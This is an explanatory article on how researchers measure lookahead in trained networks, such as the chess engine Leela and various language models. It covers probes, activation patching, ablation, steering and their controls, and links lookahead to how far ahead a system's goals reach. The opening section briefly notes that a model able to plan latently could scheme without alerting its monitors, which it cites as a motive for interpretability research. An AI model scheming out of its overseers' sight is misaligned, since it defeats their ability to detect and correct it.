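# Measuring how far ahead trained neural networks look, and what that says about their goals

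## Lookahead, plans and goals: what is being measured

Lookahead means using a possible future to choose what to do now. Chess programs have depended on it from the start. Alan Turing designed one in 1947, before there was a computer to run it, and tested it with pencil and paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. In most chess programs since, a person has written the search through future moves by hand, and its depth, the number of moves it looks ahead, is a setting that anyone can read or change.

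A neural network trained to play chess can pick strong moves, but it has no setting for how far ahead it looks. It turns a board into a move in a single run of arithmetic that nobody designed step by step. Researchers have to infer whether future moves play any part in that arithmetic. They examine the numbers the network produces along the way and alter them to see whether the chosen move changes. They have tried this on chess networks, puzzle-solving agents and language models. Part of the motive is safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a language model able to plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it.

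### A search with a depth setting

The mathematician Claude Shannon described the standard method for chess programs in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). It starts with a formula that scores a position by its material: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The formula subtracts the same values for the opponent's pieces and makes small corrections for things like weak pawns. The king counts 200, more than all the other pieces together, so that the formula accounts for checkmate. The scoring therefore defines the aim of the game, separately from how many moves ahead the program looks.

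At a depth of one, the program tries each legal move, scores the resulting position and plays the move with the highest score. At a depth of two, it also tries every reply. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score for the program, so it gives each of its own moves that score and plays the move with the highest. In Shannon's illustration, the three available moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 after the opponent's best replies, so the program plays the first. Deeper searches keep alternating between maximum and minimum scores, which is why programmers call the method minimax.

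The unit of depth is the ply, one move by one player. According to the documentation of the chess engine Stockfish, a plain minimax search needs a depth of at least 9 to find a forced checkmate in five moves, because the winner moves five times and the opponent replies four times.

Stockfish's depth setting is only a nominal measure of how far ahead it looks. A middlegame position has around thirty legal moves, and a search that examined all of them at every level could reach a depth of only perhaps eight or ten. Stockfish therefore discards most branches early and follows a few, such as checks, beyond the stated depth. At a stated depth of 50, version 15.1 considers about one and a half moves per ply, and it sometimes overlooks short mates that plain minimax would have found at a lower setting. Still, the code defines what the setting means, and a programmer could check this by logging every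 position the search visits.

### One forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, often many millions of them, come from training rather than from a programmer. The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a set of numbers and computes a new set for the next. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, or hidden state. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

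Much of the work on lookahead concerns Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-built search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and kept only the policy network, which gives a probability for every legal move in a position. Their network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and each layer holds a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. It reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess using one forward pass per position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe the newer Leela networks as playing at grandmaster level without search.

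Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning for each of about 15 billion moves and trained networks to predict those estimates. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never generates the opponent's replies. Such a network has learned a value function, an estimate of the final outcome expected from a position or a move. Stockfish produced its estimates by searching, but the network's playing strength doesn't show whether it does anything like a search internally.

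The network's fifteen layers limit how many sequential steps of calculation it can perform in a forward pass, but a layer need not correspond to a ply, so the number of layers doesn't determine how many plies ahead the network looks.

Language models raise the same problem, with words in place of moves. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a language model as a network trained to predict the next token, a word or word fragment, from the text so far. Each forward pass gives probabilities for only the next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The finished text may still have a rhyme or an argument that spans hundreds of tokens.

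Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so some of their preparation may be visible in the output. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit when the plan appears in the output and implicit when it exists only in the activations. They note that human speakers also plan their words ahead. Finding implicit planning, which Hanna and Ameisen call latent planning, takes special methods.

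### Telling lookahead from a good rule of thumb

A strong move is poor evidence of lookahead, since a rule about the current position may produce the same move. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to play them just by recognizing how the pieces are arranged. Shannon imagined the extreme case, a dictionary that lists the correct move for every possible chess position. A machine using it would play perfectly without looking beyond the current board, though nobody could build such a dictionary because it would need roughly 10^43 entries.

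In Nim, a short rule does what the dictionary would do. Two players take turns removing matches from piles. To apply the rule, a player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 give 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three. Someone who knows the rule needs to examine only the positions that the next move could leave, yet plays as well as someone who has traced every line to the end of the game.

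Behaviour alone, then, can't separate the two cases, so a definition of lookahead has to refer to the system's internal computation. A system looks ahead if it represents a future state, move or word and that representation helps to determine its present output. A heuristic is a rule that goes straight from the present position to a choice, without representing any future position. Search is lookahead that compares several possible futures. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela's choice in difficult positions depends on a representation of the move it would make after the opponent's reply, but they tested only a single line of play and left open whether the network searches. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported signs that the network compares several lines.

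Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in language models. Some internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular token or concept later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to that token or concept, which they call backward planning. For example, after the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to produce "an", the model has met both conditions.

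In one of their counterexamples, a model completing "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and may need that representation to write "Austin" two words later. The word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so this is forward planning without backward planning. In another, a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, could probably read off many of the numbers to come, but nobody would say that counting in twos takes a plan.

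*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a slightly different definition of planning. A component of the activations has to point towards a future token, and subtracting that component has to affect the token when the model continues writing. Changes to the words in between count as a consequence of planning, not as part of the test. Under both definitions, being able to decode a future token from the activations is not enough to show planning.

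### Four quantities

How far ahead a neural network looks can mean at least four things. A useful analogy is a driver who has studied a map of an unfamiliar town and is now approaching a junction with three lanes. We measure how far ahead she looks in junctions.

A network's *decodable reach* is how many steps ahead an observer can predict the future from its activations better than a stated baseline allows. Suppose a driver has her next twelve turns in mind. If a passenger could read her mind, her decodable reach would be twelve, provided the passenger couldn't have guessed the twelfth turn just by looking at the road.

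Most of those turns don't affect which lane she takes now. If the passenger misleads her about the second turn, she changes lanes, but she stays where she is if the passenger misleads her about any later one, for example by convincing her that the ninth is a left instead of a right. *Used depth* is the largest number of steps ahead at which changing the representation of a future step still changes the present choice, so hers is two.

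The road itself also requires a certain depth of lookahead. Two of the three lanes allow the correct turn at the next junction, and a driver who ignored that junction could only pick a lane at random. The *required depth*, the number of steps any system must look ahead to solve a task above chance, is therefore one. The driver looks two steps ahead because one of the two good lanes will spare her a lane change later. The town has to be unfamiliar, because a commuter who had memorised the correct lane would need no lookahead. The same caution applies to chess. A plain minimax search must look nine plies ahead to find a mate in five, but a player who recognises the pattern may find the first move at sight.

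The passenger can't tell from any of this why the driver is making the trip. She may be going to buy bread, or to sign up for a pension that starts paying in thirty years, and she would take the same lane either way. Her *goal horizon* is the length of time between her behaviour and the outcomes it is aimed at.

These gaps also occur in real networks. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can detect, from "causally active planning sites", where replacing the activations changes the output. In a range of language models, the activations at the end of a line of verse contain information about the coming rhyme, but the model does not use it at that point. In chess, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences can override the result of Leela's lookahead, so the network may not play a line of moves that it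 represents.

### The cognitive light cone

The idea of comparing minds by the reach of their goals comes from the biologist Michael Levin. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) proposes a scale for cells, animals, swarms and machines, whatever their material, based on the most distant events in space and time that a system can measure and tries to regulate. Plotted with time on one axis and space on the other, these events mark out a region around the system that Levin calls its cognitive light cone, after the diagrams of relativity theory. A tick has a tiny cone. A dog's cone includes a good deal of the past but little of the future, and Levin doubts that a dog could be taught to care about what will happen in two weeks. People plan decades ahead, and some work on problems that will outlast them.

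"Goal" is used here in a minimal sense that Levin takes from control theory, where any feedback system that works to bring about some state of affairs has a goal, whether or not it is conscious. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, and so do the cells of a body, which in his account jointly maintain organs for up to a hundred years. When a cell turns cancerous, it loses the signals that tie it to its neighbours and acts over a much shorter time frame, and it may kill its host within a year. Levin sees this as a shrinking of the goal horizon, even though the cell has no brain.

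In the later *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe the cone as the size of the goals a system can represent and pursue, from a bacterium tracking the sugar around it to a person working to stabilise food prices over the coming century. They stress that the cone's dimensions need not grow together, which makes the temporal one easier to isolate. A honey bee, for example, may navigate over a large area while its goals extend only a short way into the future.

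Levin's definition covers events that a system tries to regulate, but the future half of his diagram contains events that it "may be able to predict or anticipate". These can differ, since a weather forecaster anticipates next week's rain but does nothing to bring it about. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* separates the cone of an agent's goals from the cone of states that it could physically reach, but it does not settle whether events that the agent only predicts belong in the cone of its goals.

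The "time horizon" of an AI system has a similar name but measures something else. Levine explains that it is the length of task, counted in a skilled human's working time, at which the system succeeds about half the time. On a suite of software tasks, it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. It measures how difficult a job the system can finish, but the system's goals might extend no further than the end of the job, or far beyond it.

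Goals are hard to determine directly. Levin concedes that establishing what an unfamiliar system's goals are is "non-trivial empirical work". Lookahead seems easier to study, because researchers can read a network's activations and change them. Can the lookahead depth measured inside a network stand in for how far into the future the system's goals extend?

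## How probes and interventions test for lookahead

Researchers use probes to find out whether a network represents a future move or word. They use interventions to find out whether the network uses that representation, changing its activations during a forward pass and recording the effect on the output. Either kind of test can succeed for reasons unrelated to lookahead, so researchers put much of their work into controls.

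### Training a probe

To test whether a language model's activations contain the word it will write five tokens later, a researcher can let the model write a few thousand passages, store its activations at each position and pair them with the word that came five tokens later. She then trains a probe to predict that word from the activations, keeping the language model fixed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed networks for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Probing for lookahead uses the same method with a later word as the label.

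The simplest probe is linear. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a table of learned weights with one row for each possible answer, and b is a list of learned constants. Each answer gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A linear probe can do little calculation of its own, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the work.

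Sometimes the fact concerns a relation between two places in the network. Jenner and colleagues wanted to predict where Leela's own next move would land after the opponent's reply, given the square where its present move lands. Their probe is bilinear. Apart from a learned constant, it gives each candidate square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_t holds the activations for the square of the present move, h_y holds those for the candidate square, and U and V are learned tables of weights. The dot means multiplying the two resulting lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax over the 64 scores gives a probability for each square. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece will come from.

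### Controls for probes

A probe may do well because it has learned to solve the task itself. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The copy's layers still contain the board in scrambled form, so a probe able to work out good moves from the board alone could succeed there too. The probe reached 15% accuracy on the random copy, compared with 92% on the trained network. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe did get some useful information from the scrambled board.

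Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the language model represents parts of speech, because the probe could learn arbitrary labels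 almost as well.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation and hardly resemble language, because a word like "love" always has the same label in the control task but can be a noun or a verb in real English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probe is applied to a random network. This accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily the activations reveal which word is present, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe's power alone.

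A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success or failure on a question from a hidden state. Success is more likely at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which questions are labelled as successes. All 50 of the main probes outperformed their shuffled counterparts. In chess, players often recapture on the square where they have just lost a piece, and a probe could use this pattern as a shortcut. An equivalent control would shuffle the answers among boards with the same first move.

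A probe on text can get some tokens right from word frequency alone, since guessing "the" will sometimes be correct at any distance. *Where's the Plan?* compares linear probes with a baseline that uses only how common each token is, using continuations of 1,200 randomly chosen passages. The probes became less accurate the further ahead the token was. At eight tokens ahead, their accuracy overlapped with the baseline's at every layer of all three models tested.

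Researchers also need to score probes on positions left out of training. In chess it helps to hold out whole games, because boards one move apart are nearly identical and a probe could memorize the answer for one and reuse it for the other. Researchers also choose in advance how far ahead a probe predicts, and a probe trained for four tokens ahead can't show whether the model encodes anything about the fortieth. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* points out that each of the earlier studies of future tokens trained its probes for a fixed number of steps.

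### Predictable futures and unused information

These controls don't solve the problem of the model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose it has just written the number x, and some weighted sum of its activations equals x. A probe can predict the number k steps later by adding 2k to that sum. It needs to learn only one constant, and it works as well for k = 100 as for k = 1. Yet the model only has to represent the current number and the rule for getting the next. A stronger baseline would solve this by predicting the future from the visible input with any simple rule. Here it would match the probe at every distance, so the decodable reach would be zero.

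Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. *ParaScopes* (2025) defines a model as planning at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if researchers can decode information about that content before the model writes it. This definition is useful because researchers can test it without knowing how the model works. But under this definition, a model that counts in twos or always writes the same word is planning.

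Even when the future is hard to guess from the input, the network may not use the information a probe finds. A probe can learn any pattern in the activations that predicts the right answer, whether or not later layers use that pattern. For example, a model continuing a story needs to represent the setting. If stories set on farms often mention cows, a probe can learn to predict "cow" from the model's representation of the farm, even if the model has not yet selected an animal.

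Hanna and Ameisen gave language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers of Llama-3 8B (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They then replaced every layer's activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept their original one. This is good evidence that the final position didn't hold a decisive plan. It doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, since the models could still use the activations for the rest of the prompt.

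Instead of using probes, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress the hidden states of the prompt into one of a limited number of codes and do the same for the text that follows. They count how often each pair of codes occurs together and use the counts to compute the mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If each code has two equally common values and the two codes always match, the mutual information is one bit. If the codes are independent, it is zero. The result depends on the number of codes and on what the compression discards, so they use it only to compare cases within the same experiment. It also doesn't show that the model uses the shared information, since the two halves of a list of even numbers would share plenty of information even without lookahead.

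### Patching activations

Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with those from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the calculation continue. If this makes "Paris" more likely, those activations carried information about the landmark. She can repeat this for each layer and position to map where the information is at each stage.

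In chess, the clean input is a puzzle and the corrupted input is the same board with a small change, such as a missing piece. To test for lookahead, the researcher patches the network's activations for the square where a future move would land. If the network then gives the correct present move a lower probability, its output depended on information stored at that square.

A researcher can patch in either direction, and the results may differ. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that works only if two others, A and B, both supply the right signal. Corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If the component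 instead needs just one of the two signals, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works, but restoring A alone is enough to repair it. An experiment in a single direction can therefore miss A and B even though both matter.

### Measuring the effect in log odds

The size of an effect is hard to judge from probabilities alone. The odds of a move with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. If an intervention changes the probability of the correct move from p to q, its effect is the reduction

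ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

For example, if a move has a probability of 50%, its odds are 1 and its log odds are 0. An intervention that reduces the log odds by 2 lowers the odds to e^−2, or about 0.135, and the probability to 0.135/1.135, or about 12%. The same reduction in log odds would lower a probability of 99% to 93%, or a probability of 5% to 0.7%.

Log odds suit the way networks work because a network's components add to or subtract from each possible move's logit, its raw score before the final softmax. Adding 2 to one move's logit alone raises that move's log odds by exactly 2, whatever the starting point. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, the same addition could change the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

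For language models, researchers prefer a similar measure, the difference between the logits of two chosen answers, such as "Rome" and "Paris", which ignores any change that raises the logits of all cities equally. Both measures can also change simply because an intervention damages the network, since pushing it towards random guessing lowers its confidence in the right answer. Jenner and colleagues therefore compared the effect of patching a future move's square with the largest effect of patching the other, supposedly unrelated squares on the same board. Averages can also mislead, because a mean reduction of 2 could come from a moderate effect in every puzzle or a very large effect in a few.

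### Cutting a connection

In ablation, the researcher sets some activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes everything those activations carried, whereas patching swaps in activations from another input and so changes only what differs between the two inputs.

Ablation can still be very precise. Leela and most language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads copy information between positions. For every pair of positions, a head computes a weight that determines how much information passes from one to the other. With 64 squares, a head in Leela has 4,096 such weights, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. For a future move to influence the present one, information about it has to reach the present move's square. Jenner and colleagues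 took one head and set the single weight for that route to zero. As a control, they set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together, which had a much smaller effect.

Researchers often try to combine ablation with probing by deleting what a probe has found. If h is the activation vector and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, they replace h with h − (h · w)w. That probe then gives the same output for every input. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the information usually survives. Suppose a network stores a fact y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. The deletion leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can use the second number. The network fails if its later layers use the first number and is unaffected if they use the second, so neither outcome establishes whether it needed y.

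In networks trained on tasks such as keeping track of nested brackets, Jiang found that deleting a single direction could make a representation seem irrelevant to the task. But a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the information was still there. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until linear probes did no better than chance, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the full deletion reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. The models therefore relied on these representations for most of their task accuracy. This procedure could still miss information that a network encodes non-linearly.

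### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the output in a particular direction. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give a common recipe based on averages:

h′ = h + α(μ_new − μ_old)

In a test for a planned rhyme, μ_old could be the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "day", and μ_new the average for lines that rhyme with "light". α scales the added vector. If the model then ends its next line with "night", the vector has controlled a future word. If the words before "night" also change to lead up to it, that is evidence of backward planning too.

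Researchers choose how strongly to steer a model, and the results can depend on that choice, as Hanna and Ameisen found when they steered models towards particular words in stories. Strong enough steering might make a model write a word that it would never have prepared for by itself. Steering shows that a representation of this kind can control what comes later, but not that the model had one when it ran without steering.

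### Sparse features and feature circuits

Patching and steering require the researcher to guess in advance what the network might represent. Sparse features allow a more open search. A single activation usually responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate one part of each layer of a language model. A transcoder takes the activations h that enter that part and computes

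z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

The transcoder then predicts the part's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Training adjusts the tables W and constants b to make the predictions accurate while keeping most entries in z at zero. The function f is simple, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry in z is a feature, and ideally it responds to one concept. The transcoders for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer. A researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

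A feature circuit is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a given input. To compute it, Hanna and Ameisen insert the transcoders into the model, add a correction for their errors, and hold the attention weights and certain scaling factors fixed. This makes the interactions between features linear, so they can calculate each feature's direct contribution to the next exactly. However, the circuit omits any influence a feature has by changing the attention weights.

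The diagram suggests which features to test. In the prompt about the person who handles financial records, the circuit had "accountant" features that led to "an". Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero where a model chose the right article and multiplied them by five where it chose the wrong one. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active features. They also repeated the test with all other features frozen and found much weaker effects. So the "accountant" features worked largely through intermediate features for "a" and "an", not just through a built-in association between "accountant" and "an".

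Failing to find a feature is harder to interpret. In a similar task with numbers, Hanna and Ameisen found features for 1 more often than for larger numbers, and they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the missing features or the transcoders had failed to detect them. Researchers may also extract different circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, using coarser components than features. The circuits differed between common and rare words, and even between repeated runs on similar words. Yet a core that most of them shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Different circuit diagrams therefore don't necessarily show that a model plans in different ways.

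### How interventions go wrong

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate the components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss the ones that identify the answer as a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Likewise, if a corrupted chess board leaves the best future move unchanged, a patch may copy in the same representation it was supposed to disrupt.

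A drastic change, by contrast, alters almost everything, so it reveals little about lookahead. To avoid both problems, Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to each board and used a smaller, weaker version of Leela to choose among them. They kept the changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. Such changes are more likely to matter for tactical reasons that a simple rule of thumb would miss.

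Another worry is that patched activations may be unlike any that the network produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper reports that several common intervention methods also produce unnatural activations in real networks. Many of these differences are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others can activate pathways that the network never uses on natural inputs.

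*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how such a pathway can produce an illusion. One direction in activation space may differ between the two inputs but have no effect on later layers, while a second direction would affect the output but normally stays constant. A patch along the diagonal between them picks up the difference in the first direction and writes part of it into the second. The output then changes as if the researcher had found the representation the network uses, though neither direction plays that role in a normal run.

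Liu and Chen tested how well researchers could detect this by planting hidden pathways in four language models and carrying out 1.4 million interventions. They could switch these pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. Measuring a patched activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbours helped little, and in one task it did worse than chance. A better test restricted later neurons to their natural ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared, but it became unreliable when the pathway kept every neuron within its range.

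In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method that searches for an effective direction after excluding the most obvious ones. A plain patch from a real input seems to be a safer test of lookahead than a direction optimised to produce the desired result.

Networks can also compensate for damage. In some language models, backup attention heads take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally do a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves the original component looking less important than it is. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the problem as an equation:

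noising score = denoising score + interaction

The interaction is the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and either a main head or its backup is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring the main head in a corrupted run raises the result from 0 to 1, so the denoising score is 1. Corrupting it in a clean run changes nothing, because the backup still works, so the noising score is 0 and the interaction is −1.

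The two scores can rank the same heads very differently. Their rank correlation was 0.996 for pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, but as low as 0.15 on a task that involved keeping track of names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two inputs produce similar activations, which is another reason to change the input as little as possible.

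Finally, a plan may be spread over many components, each with a small effect. Disabling them one at a time may never change the top move, even though together they determine it. Adding up individual scores doesn't solve this. In GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling all 144 attention heads reduced performance on the name-tracking task by less than disabling the 26 heads of the known circuit. Researchers would have to test groups of components, and the number of possible groups is enormous.

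### What a result can establish

A probe that beats a suitable baseline shows that the activations contain information about the future. Patching or ablating activations can show that they affect the output, and the case for lookahead is much stronger if those same activations also encode a future move or word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts it as strong evidence for a proposed mechanism when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simplified version of the mechanism preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples.

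A positive result shows only that lookahead exists in the cases tested. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not, because these seemed most likely to need lookahead. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

A negative result shows only that a particular test didn't find lookahead. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong. In those positions the network might have been following another line of play, which a test built around the correct solution would have missed.

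## Lookahead in a chess network

Three studies have tested the same version of Leela for lookahead. Jenner and colleagues studied the move it would make after the opponent's reply, and Cruz extended their tests to later moves and to positions with two promising lines. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined thousands of positions in which the lookahead seems to work but Leela plays the wrong move. A sceptic could still argue that Leela has only learned a huge number of tactical patterns, and some of the findings fit that reading fairly well.

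### Trained to predict a search

As a full engine, Leela uses its network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike plain minimax, this search doesn't examine every move to a fixed depth. It adds positions to a tree one at a time. Each round starts from the current position and works down the tree, following at each point the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions already reached through move a. P(a) is the probability the network gives that move, N(a) is how often the search has followed it, and N is the total number of visits to all the available moves. The second term is large for moves the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them. The factor c sets the weight of this term. When a round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program passes the result back up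 the path. The sign changes at every ply because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The visit counts then become training data. If a search visits one move 75 times and another 25 times, the network should learn to give them probabilities of 75% and 25%. Sandmann and colleagues explain that training does this by reducing the cross-entropy

−Σ π(a) ln p(a)

where π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is the network's probability for it. The sum is smallest when the two match. A second output, called the value head, learns from the final result of each game and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. It shares all 15 layers with the policy output, which chooses the moves.

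Training therefore pushes the network to predict, in a single forward pass, what a search would conclude after looking ahead. The network might do this by looking ahead itself, or by learning to recognise the kinds of position in which the search tends to visit a certain move most often.

The layout of the network makes it unusually easy to study. Each layer holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and has 24 attention heads to move information between squares. (Jenner and colleagues give the total size as 109 million parameters, Sandmann and colleagues as about 95 million.) After the last layer, the policy output computes two lists of numbers for every square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. The score for moving from square x to square y is

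score(x, y) = s_x · t_y

where s_x is the starting list for x and t_y is the ending list for y. The present move thus depends directly on the activations at only two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might store future moves in the same way, on the squares where those moves would start or end.

### The move after the reply

To test this, they needed positions where a rule of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. In all three studies, a "move" is a single ply, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves more than 10% probability. To make sure the line was fairly forced, they kept only puzzles in which Leela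 gave each of the player's moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead here, the activations at h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

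They do matter, both in this puzzle and on average across the others. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's target square and the square altered on the corrupted board, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

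The square that matters most changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is the altered square, because nothing else differs between the two boards yet. In the middle layers it is the third move's target square, and in the last few it is the first move's target square. This is roughly what one would expect if the network worked out the third move and then used it to choose the first.

One attention head seems to make part of that transfer. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first's. Setting only that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.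 The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the future move. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. In the example, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked this flow out of the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that would move there. They left open the connection to the square it would come from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the flow out of a random square, had little effect.

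The probe's accuracy on the third move, 92% compared with 15% on the random copy, fits this account but depends partly on the choice of puzzles. When the opponent has several reasonable replies, the player's next move depends on which one the opponent chooses, so there may be no single third move to decode.

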